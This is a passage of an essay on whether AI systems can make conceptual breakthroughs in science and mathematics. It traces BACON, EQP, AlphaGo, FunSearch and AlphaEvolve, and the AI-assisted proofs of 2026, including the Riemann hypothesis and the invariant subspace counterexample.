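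Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table uses distances the group gave to one version of BACON, with the Earth's distance as 1. The periods, in years, follow from the daily motions the program received.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.616 | 1.175 | 0.851 | 1.000 |
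| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

1. Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other and gets D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant apart from a small error that the program tolerates.

The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law. The program finds this law in three steps, using no knowledge of what a planet is.

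BACON's success here depends on its heuristics more than it seems to. A quadratic curve also passes exactly through the same three planets, but BACON prefers the right law because its makers built it to look for products and ratios, and many laws of physics happen to have that form. Adding Saturn to the table would rule out the quadratic, which predicts that a planet at 9.5 times the Earth's distance takes about 47 years to go round the Sun, when Saturn really takes about 29.5.

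The usual objection is that people had done the hard part before the program started. Collins says that BACON only found a pattern in data that already fitted Kepler's laws. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that the programmers gave BACON's first version data on three imaginary planets, made up to fit the third law exactly. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found that law. He looked for the proportions of music and geometry in the heavens, thought of the law in March 1618, rejected it after a miscalculation, and returned to it in May.

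Heeffer's other example is the law of refraction, which says how light bends when it enters water. BACON received the sines of the angles, and the law is that the ratio of the sines is constant, so the choice of sines gave most of the answer away. The table that scholars actually used for centuries came from Ptolemy, who appears to have smoothed his measurements to fit an arithmetical pattern. If n is the angle at which light arrives, in tens of degrees, his angle in the water is exactly

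(33n − n²) / 4

At 80 degrees this formula gives 50 degrees, but the true angle is about 48. A program that looked for a neat pattern in the historical table would have found this formula instead of the law.

Simon's side had answers to some of this. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, say they wanted methods sufficient for making discoveries and did not aim to explain the historical details, though Heeffer quotes the group making bolder claims elsewhere. They also acknowledge that in BACON.6, the version they describe, the user supplies the variables, the values to try and the forms of law to consider. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Simon and a colleague gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using heuristics like BACON's. So people can reach the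 law without Kepler's belief in celestial harmony if they are given the right two columns of figures.

Choosing two columns from a list is not especially hard. If astronomers had recorded ten quantities for each planet, a program could try all 45 pairs in a moment. The hard part is having the right quantity on the list. "Distance from the Sun" is a natural thing to tabulate only for somebody who thinks the planets go round the Sun, so this column of BACON's table already contained Copernicus's conceptual breakthrough.

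BACON did produce something like a concept in another case. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained why mixtures of hot and cold liquids settle at puzzling temperatures. In an example from his lectures, equal volumes of water at 100 degrees and mercury at 150 settle at 120 rather than the average, 125. The mercury loses 30 degrees while the water gains 20, so a given volume of mercury must hold two thirds as much heat per degree as the same volume of water. Black called this property specific heat. The data had been in a standard textbook for decades, but others had failed to make sense of them.

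When BACON found that a number in its formula changed with the substance, it assigned each substance a new numerical property, and this property was specific heat. The concept was not in the program's data, but its programmers had supplied the rule for inventing such properties and had chosen temperature, quantity and substance as the variables. BACON is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a program cannot form any new theoretical term, though its new terms always had the same simple form.

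### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. It took nearly four decades. The theorem concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules were enough to define it. Two say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

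not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski and others tried the problem without success. Some years later the mathematician Steve Winker showed that deriving any one of a few simpler conditions from the three rules would solve it. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory then wrote a program called EQP, which substitutes equations into one another to get new ones, uses the simpler results to shorten the rest, and discards equations that grow too long. In October 1996, after searching for about eight days, EQP derived one of Winker's conditions, with a proof that mathematicians could check by hand.

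EQP had no existing proof to repeat, so it is a clearer answer to the claim than AM or BACON. It also shows how much a search can achieve without learning or any model of what the symbols mean. People supplied the question, the three rules, Winker's reduction of the problem, and the settings that kept the search manageable. EQP's proof introduced no definition or method that changed how people think about algebra, so it is not evidence for or against machines making conceptual breakthroughs.

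### AlphaGo's move 37

EQP's makers decided in advance which equations were worth keeping. Judging moves by rules set in advance is much harder in the board game Go, where a stone's value may depend on what happens dozens of moves later. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned this judgement instead. One neural network learned from records of human games to predict a strong player's moves, and another learned to estimate who was winning. A search used both to explore possible continuations.

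In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly consider playing at that stage. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human professional would play there at about 1 in 10,000, and some spectators suspected a bug. AlphaGo won the game and the match, and Lee said afterwards that the move had convinced him the program was creative.

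The program could still choose the move because its search did not simply follow the prediction. In the version that DeepMind described in early 2016, the search gives each possible move a score and follows the highest:

score = average result so far + 5 × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the predicted probability of the move, N the number of continuations the search has tried from this position, and n the number that began with this move. Results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In an invented example, a favourite with p = 0.5 began half the continuations and averages 0.1, while an untried move has p = 0.0001 and an average of 0. After 10,000 continuations the favourite scores 0.15 and the untried move 0.05, so the search ignores the untried move. After 100,000 the scores are about 0.12 and 0.16, and the search tries it. If it then turns out well, its average rises and the search goes back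 to it.

With enough search, a system can therefore choose an idea that the human record makes very improbable, provided that it evaluates the results with something better than that record. AlphaGo used the rules of Go and a network that estimated the chance of winning. Its evaluations drew partly on games it had played against itself, which contained information that no human had supplied.

Whether move 37 was an insight depends on what the word means. In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina applied the standards used to study problem solving in animals. Psychologists credit an ape or a crow with insight if it seems to work out a solution in its head instead of by physical trial and error. Halina argued that AlphaGo's search does something similar, because it tries out scenarios before acting. But she thought AlphaGo lacked another important part of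 creative problem solving, the ability to use what one knows in a different domain. It could not have used what it learned about Go to play chess.

This is a reasonable verdict on insight in the animal psychologist's sense. The case is weaker in the Gestalt sense, where the solver sees the problem in a new way, because AlphaGo searched the same kind of tree on every move. The human players did change how they saw the game. Professionals took up ideas from AlphaGo and its successors, such as invading a corner much earlier than their teachers had recommended. A field therefore adopted a machine's ideas, although that field is a game with fixed rules.

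Ten years after move 37, Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, who had left Google DeepMind to found a company, published an essay arguing that language models cannot reason. 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) reports the essay and the debate that followed. Graepel says that AlphaGo found move 37 through search, and that its intuition, which people credit for the move, would have rejected it. In his view a language model has only the intuition, and a chain of thought just continues the same next-token prediction, with no separate mechanism to track which hypotheses are still open and how strong the evidence is for each.

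David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that people fail this test too, since they have no belief record that anyone can inspect and they make up explanations afterwards. Graepel replied that people reason badly on their own but much better with pencil, paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that giving language models similar tools should then be enough.

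I think Duvenaud's argument is the stronger one. OpenAI's model had already solved the unit distance problem in May, without an outside search program if Bubeck's account is right, so the missing mechanism is evidently not necessary for hard mathematics. Graepel also asked whether such models have produced a powerful new scientific theory. His opponent in that discussion conceded that they had not, and blamed how developers train them rather than their basic design.

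### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Most research problems have no equivalent of Go's rule for deciding who has won, but for some, a person can write a short program that scores any proposed answer. Google DeepMind built two generate-and-test systems for such problems, with a language model as the generator.

The first, FunSearch, appeared in December 2023 and produced the bin-packing rule that Duede and Friedman discuss. It also made progress on the cap-set problem. The eight-dimensional grid has three positions along each dimension, or 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest known set with no three in a line had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The 2016 proof that Gowers uses as his test addresses a different side of the problem by limiting how large such sets can be.

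People wrote most of the program that built the set. The program went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. The language model rewrote only the short function that assigned the priorities, starting from a version that gave every point the same priority. The scoring program counted the points in the finished set. Checking that a set contains no lines takes little computation because any two points in this grid are in line with exactly one other point, so a set of 512 needs only 130,816 checks, one for each pair.

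The 512-point set was new, so the model cannot have copied it. The model was an ordinary code-writing model from before the reasoning models. It did not need to be good at mathematics, because scoring filtered out its useless suggestions, which were most of them. The surviving answers were programs, so people could also read them. In a program for a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry that nobody had told the model to use. They then searched only among sets with that symmetry and improved a general bound on the original problem.

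AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, with stronger models that could rewrite much longer programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice reduces the 64 to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so a program can use it repeatedly on larger matrices. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, five rounds take (48/49)⁵, or about 90 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs.

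The researchers supplied a standard program that searches for such methods by making many small numerical adjustments. AlphaEvolve changed this program, and each version's score was the smallest number of multiplications for which it found an exact method. AlphaEvolve therefore improved a way of searching for answers, which is closer to the discovery of heuristics that Lenat wanted from EURISKO. The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters and beat it on about a fifth. This record makes it hard to attribute the matrix result to luck, but it covers only problems for which someone could write a scoring function.

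Writing the score can itself require the new idea. Using fewer multiplications was an obvious goal in 1969, but scoring theories of light and motion in 1905 would have been harder. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory that kept the ether and made the same predictions as Einstein's, so the two would have tied on a score that measured only how well they predicted experiments. Einstein's would have won only if the score also penalised assumptions that make no difference to any measurement, such as an undetectable ether. Somebody would have had to think of that penalty and believe that it mattered.

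## What was new in the AI proofs of 2026

AlphaEvolve could improve gradually because a person had written a program that scored every attempt. Attempts to prove a famous conjecture can rarely be scored this way, because a partial proof may be worthless. Even so, reasoning models began to settle famous conjectures in May 2026, and by December they had settled several that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

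Each of these results is new, but whether any of them contains a new concept depends on the content of its proof and where the ideas came from. The strongest cases are the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and people played a different part in each.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

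Finer grids can give more pairs of points one unit apart. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, one unit is five steps. A point well inside the grid then has twelve others one unit away. Four are five steps along a row or column, and eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other. This gives about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen such points and about 8n pairs, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49.

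The gain comes from the factors of 65. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 and 13 are not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair always gives a number of length √65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and each result can be rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives sixteen numbers of that length. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, but the primes get larger, so the grid has to get larger too.

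Erdős showed that the best grids have at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed δ above zero the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+δ). OpenAI's model refuted this by describing arrangements, as large as anyone likes, that beat n^(1+δ) for one fixed δ.

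The model's construction keeps the primes small and makes the number system bigger. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Choose a number system in which each number has m complex coordinates instead of one. A suitable prime now splits into m pairs of factors instead of one pair, so a single prime gives 2^m choices.
2. Discard the choices that do not correspond to actual numbers in the system. With enough suitable primes at least B^m choices remain, for some B above 1.
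3. Fill a region with grid points of this system, which takes about C^m points.
4. Keep only the first coordinate of each point, which puts all the points on a flat sheet. The chosen steps have length one in every coordinate, so the points they connect are still one unit apart.

With n = C^m points, each point has about B^m = n^(log B / log C) neighbours. For example, if B were 2 and C were 1,000, each point would have about n^0.1 neighbours, and there would be about n^1.1 pairs. The exponent does not shrink as n grows, as long as B and C stay fixed while m rises. In most sequences of number systems, C rises with m. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that in some sequences it does not, and the refutation relies on their work.

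Almost every ingredient of the refutation is old. Erdős's own grids already used factorisation in one number system. The new idea was to let the number system grow with the number of points. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan called the refutation a real conceptual advance, built from small new abstractions and ideas already in the literature. The growing number system is a fair example of such an abstraction. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers as saying that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers still thinks that nobody should credit the solution itself to a human.

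Of the five questions to ask about a claimed breakthrough, this case does best on whose idea it was, because people supplied only the problem, and the model decided to look for a counterexample and worked out how to build one. The evidence on adoption is weaker. The refutation overturned the field's assumption that grids are about as good as anything can be, but geometers would have dropped that assumption after any counterexample, even one a computer found by trying arrangements at random, so overturning it can't be what makes an advance conceptual. Better evidence would be geometers using growing number systems on other distance problems, which Schneier's hypothetical expert in algebraic number theory could have shown them how to do long ago.

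### The Riemann hypothesis and its October precursor

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but a formula that goes back to Gauss gives a good estimate of how many there are below any number x. There are about 24.7 quadrillion primes below 10¹⁸, and the formula misses by about 22 million. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is a billion in this example.

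In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to a function of complex numbers now called the zeta function. Each zero of this function, apart from some harmless ones, adds a wave to the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part σ, the height of its wave grows like x^σ. The real parts of these zeros are symmetric about ½, so a zero with real part 0.4 has a partner with real part 0.6. The error is therefore smallest if every one of them has real part exactly ½, and Riemann guessed that they all do. Mathematicians have since proved hundreds of results that assume he was right, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates 2026), an account for lay readers.

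The problem had a reputation for needing new concepts. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution will take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas.

The first big step came on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results at once. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Number theorists had long expected that any such proof would introduce new concepts. When they examined this one, they found hidden connections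 between old concepts and no new ones, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who helped to pioneer some of the techniques in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

This is a problem for anyone who treats a famous theorem as proof of a conceptual breakthrough, because the experts had wrongly judged that this one would require new concepts. It is also a problem for the leap argument. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, another pioneer of the techniques, said that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. So an AI system gave number theorists most of what they wanted from their central problem without a leap of the kind Zahavy describes.

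### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline, which starts with an argument in OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November. He therefore started partly from an AI system's work.

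Alpöge recognised in that argument a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had devised in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over at each. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so

number of solutions ≤ degree / multiplicity

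where the multiplicity is the number of times the polynomial is zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero once at each solution allows up to 1,000 solutions. If it is zero ten times at each, it allows only 100. Much of the method's strength therefore comes from the multiplicity, and OpenAI's argument had none to speak of.

Multiplicity is hard to get for whole numbers because a polynomial has a repeated zero at a point when its first few derivatives are also zero there, and whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale version of that setting. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain would play the role of one more repetition of the zero.

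Claude then proposed using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there were tens like it.

In Alpöge's account, Riemann posed the question, Stepanov supplied the method, and an OpenAI model adapted a weak form of the method to whole numbers. Alpöge saw what this version lacked and where to look for it, and Claude worked out much of how to get there. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his account may overstate Claude's contribution. But he also admits to little mastery of one of the proof's main subjects, the theory of such symmetric functions for larger groups of symmetries, so the technical ideas there are unlikely to have been his. Quanta Magazine judges that, unlike other recent AI results,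 this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have been on the way to a proof. He had shared a draft of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians some months before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz describes the approach as distinct and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. If it works, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will join Merton's list of multiple discoveries.

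### How the Riemann proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into three steps.

1. The proof constructs a weighted sum over the primes up to x, adjusted so that its expected value is about zero. It shows that this sum stays below x^(½ + 9ε) everywhere between some number Y and Y^(3/2). Here Y can be as large as anyone likes and ε as small. The chains of theta lifts belong to this step.
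2. A zero with real part above ½ would break this ceiling. If there were one with real part 0.6, the sum would swing by about x^0.6, whereas the ceiling for ε = 0.01 is x^0.59. For large enough x the swing is bigger. The wave goes up as well as down, so a ceiling is enough to rule it out, and the proof needs no matching floor.
3. Since the zeros come in pairs on either side of ½ and none lies to the right, none lies to the left.

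According to the guide, the second and third steps are well understood and all the difficulty is in the first. The new ideas must therefore also be in the first step, which is the hardest for people to read.

### A proof that few people can read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a short note but no explanatory paper. Within a day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as experts state it. The note was much less helpful, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

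Alpöge had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or smaller than ½. He called the version a travesty of "slop" and decided not to publish it.

For a short time, mathematicians knew for certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had almost no idea why. Something similar happened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Nobody could follow every case, and many mathematicians complained that the proof didn't explain why the theorem was true. The Riemann proof may differ, because the guide's outline suggests it has a few central ideas along with a great deal of detail.

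On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length of the first version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed it with six separate checkers. Much of the first version's length therefore had nothing to do with its ideas. But a short Lean proof can be as hard to understand as a long one, because code is often shortened by compressing steps that a human reader would want spelled out.

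Explanations in ordinary mathematical language are coming more slowly. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It explains how the proof fits together but leaves the hardest parts to Lean. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but states that it does not derive the central arithmetic bound. Two weeks after the announcement, both accounts still had the same gap, in the step that the guide identifies as the difficult one. Mathematicians clearly want to close it. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*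 (2026).

People have already turned an AI proof into something they understand. In the summer of 2026, Claude made a large advance on a related problem while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine reached the same result by a more intuitive route and then went further. He compared Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site, where people would dig carefully to learn how it got there. By this comparison, the machine can find a true result, but someone else still has to understand it.

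An unread proof may not give anyone a concept. RAND's sign of a conceptual advance was people saying "I get it now", and hardly anyone has said that about the Riemann proof yet. Williams wrote on 24 November that the proof's length, breadth and rough state made it impossible to say whether it would yield ideas for other areas. An idea that exists only as a definition somewhere in 17 million lines is much like the concepts on AM's list before Lenat picked out the good ones.

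However, a program can now import a definition from a Lean library and use it to prove new theorems, even if no person has ever understood what the definition is for. Suppose that one definition from the Riemann proof turns up in hundreds of later machine proofs on unrelated problems. It would then be useful in the way a good mathematical concept is, and anyone could count the uses. Some mathematicians would still not call this a conceptual breakthrough, because it would not change how any person thinks. They would have a point if a concept is something a person holds in mind, but that would be a claim about human understanding, and the leap argument is supposed to be about what machines can reach.

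### The invariant subspace problem

The counterexample Anthropic released on 2 December is far easier to read. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling, as a rotation does. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, when a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant line.

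Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions, and one version consists of all infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. The problem is whether every operator on it that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points come arbitrarily close to. The operator that shifts every list one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no invariant line, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace.

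If an operator T is a counterexample, then for every non-zero point x, combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on must come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. These combinations, together with all the points they come arbitrarily close to, form a closed invariant subspace, which must be the whole space if T has no invariant subspace of the required kind. The shift is not a counterexample because a list that begins with zero leads only to other lists that begin with zero.

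The invariant subspace problem is hard because the subspace must be closed. Without that requirement, every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space would have a nontrivial invariant subspace, because the finite linear combinations of a nonzero vector and the vectors obtained by applying the operator to it repeatedly never fill the space. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked that the Lean proof is about closed subspaces and that the space is a Hilbert space.

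The second point matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built operators with no closed invariant subspace in the 1980s, but on other infinite-dimensional spaces, known as Banach spaces, in which points have lengths but need not have angles between them. Claude's operator consists of infinitely many small shifting blocks coupled together. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained explanation of it within days. The Lean files are 3,753 lines long, short enough for a specialist to read in full.

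People seem to have contributed least to this proof. According to the paper, an internal Claude research model supplied the construction, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

Claude's construction had the same aim as Enflo's and Read's, to spread every starting point everywhere, so a sceptic could say that Claude carried a known strategy over to a harder space. But specialists had known that strategy for almost forty years without making it work on Hilbert space, and Enflo himself came to argue for the opposite answer. In 2023 he and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every such operator on Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace, and Claude's counterexample contradicts both. This makes it a stronger example of a result that goes against expert belief than the Riemann hypothesis, which nearly everyone had expected to be true.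 How new the method is depends on how far the coupled blocks differ from the constructions of the 1980s, and specialists have had only a few days to compare them.

### How many problems have fallen

Individual cases may mislead, because companies publicise their best results. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a fairer sample because the Clay Mathematics Institute named them in 2000, long before anyone could know which would suit AI. According to TechSpot, people working without AI have solved one in the 26 years since, while mathematicians and companies using AI solved two in roughly three months. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

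Seven problems are a small sample, though, and larger counts are less reliable. For OpenAI's October release, Quanta Magazine gives 377 results, Williams gives 706, and TechSpot gives 722 papers. None of these counts includes the problems that the models failed to solve.

The October and November results on the Riemann hypothesis are both proofs. The Next Web has pointed out that the AI results people quote most are counterexamples rather than proofs. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture is one, and so is the counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture that an Anthropic model found in the summer.

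All this is good evidence that AI systems can now settle hard questions, but much weaker evidence that they can form new concepts. A list of famous problems contains only those people could already state, so it leaves out any question that would take a new concept to ask. Whether a result is a proof or a counterexample also doesn't show whether it contains a new concept. The unit distance refutation, a counterexample, brought a new idea into geometry, while the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis contained no new concept.

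In complexity theory, the study of how much work a calculation takes, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP. This settles a question from the late 1970s about two similar formulas for a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the proofs establish that no method can calculate the permanent with only a modest number of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in the field, for now.

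### Who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes problem shows how hard it can be to establish whose idea a proof contains. The problem was whether a flow that obeys the equations can develop infinite speeds, and OpenAI's September proof showed that it can, at least under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof with Alpöge, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. According to Williams, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. If Buckmaster is right, the September result is weaker evidence that a machine can come up with an idea, but it is still just as good evidence that a machine can carry one out.

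Mathematicians have no settled rule for crediting AI proofs. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, states that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. OpenAI signs its AI-written results with the company's name, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine several things, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility and being able to answer questions. Alpöge takes responsibility for the Riemann proof but cannot yet answer every question about it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its million-dollar prize for solving the hypothesis, and its president said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

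Only the first item on Holmes's list is relevant to the leap argument. A model that had the idea but could not take responsibility for it would still be a counterexample to Zahavy's claim, and a mathematician can sign the paper without having had the idea.

### Old questions and existing mathematics

People posed all the problems above, often generations ago, and AI systems settled them within existing mathematics. This is the most common objection to calling any of this work conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and the unit distance conjecture from 1946. The Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the invariant subspace counterexample use only Lean's three standard axioms.

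However, the point about axioms proves little. Mathematicians can define almost every concept of the past two centuries within the usual axioms. Groups, which mathematicians use to study symmetry, need no new axiom, and neither do Hilbert spaces. A proof that needs no new axioms can still contain a definition that reorganises a subject. If "within existing mathematics" only means "from the usual axioms", the objection would apply to Galois's work too.

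The point about old questions is better, but many human breakthroughs also answered old questions. Bolyai and Lobachevsky worked on a problem about parallel lines that went back to Euclid. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer worked on old problems about whole numbers, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and found that in some number systems a number can break into primes in more than one way. He invented "ideal numbers" to fix this, and algebraists developed them into ideals, a basic concept of modern algebra. The unit distance refutation depends on ideals, since the second step of its construction sorts them into those that correspond to actual numbers and those that do not.

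Defenders of the AI results often argue that hard proofs *require* new concepts, so a system that can prove hard theorems must be forming them. History gives this some support, and Bessis's account of how definitions made his own proof possible adds to it. But the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a clear exception. Experts expected its proof to need new concepts, but when they studied it they found old ones arranged in a new way. A proof's difficulty therefore doesn't show that it contains new concepts, and someone has to examine each proof to find out.

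The human cases also produced new questions, which have been harder to find in the AI cases. For about three centuries mathematicians knew formulas for equations up to the fourth degree and looked for one for the fifth. Around 1830 Évariste Galois, who knew of Niels Abel's proof that no general formula exists, asked which particular equations can be solved by formula and what feature of an equation decides this. The answer was the group of symmetries of its solutions. Galois's question was better than the one he started from, and it created a new subject. OpenAI's model answered Erdős's question as Erdős had posed it, and so far nobody has pointed to a new question that its answer raised.

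The Riemann proof is perhaps the most likely to produce such a change. Stepanov's method needs multiplicity, which requires something like a derivative, and whole numbers do not have one. Number theorists might come to treat long chains of theta lifts as a substitute for the derivative, and ask what else they can "differentiate" this way. That would be a new concept in Galois's sense. According to Alpöge, the analogy that pointed towards it was mostly his own, and Claude came up with the chain of √X lifts, which nobody else seems to have thought of trying.

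## Discovery in physics and biology

Claude's chain of √X lifts was a strange suggestion, but a check in Lean confirmed that the finished proof was correct. Physicists and biologists have nothing like Lean. Leverrier explained the odd orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and he was right. He proposed another to explain Mercury's orbit, and 56 years passed before Einstein showed that Newton's theory was at fault. Both guesses were sensible, and no program could have shown astronomers at the time which was right.

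### Choosing data and theories without a verifier

An anomaly may simply be a mistake. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, seemed to have travelled the 730 kilometres from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy about 60 billionths of a second faster than light would have. Theorists posted dozens of papers explaining the result, and some months later the team found a badly connected cable. Suppose that such an experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden fault, that relativity has a 1 in a million chance of failing in this way, and that either would produce the early arrival. A fault is then 10,000 times more likely. But a scientist who always blamed the equipment would have dismissed Bell Burnell's "scruff" as interference and missed the first pulsar.

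Data can also omit the cause of the pattern it shows. After London's cholera outbreak of 1849, the physician William Farr found that deaths decreased steadily with height above the Thames, and concluded that foul air collected in low places. Low districts were in fact closer to contaminated river water. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak but could never have inferred that a microbe in the water caused cholera, because nobody had recorded anything of that kind.

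This is true of a program that only fits the table. But the London doctor John Snow worked out that water carried cholera decades before most doctors accepted that a microbe caused it. Cholera attacks the gut, so he reasoned that people must swallow whatever causes it. He therefore needed to know which company supplied water to the houses where people had died, and in 1854 he and an assistant went door to door to find out. Customers of one company, which took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, had 315 deaths per 10,000 houses. Customers of a rival that had moved its intake upstream had 37. A language model could write an argument like Snow's, but somebody would still have to go to the houses and collect the data.

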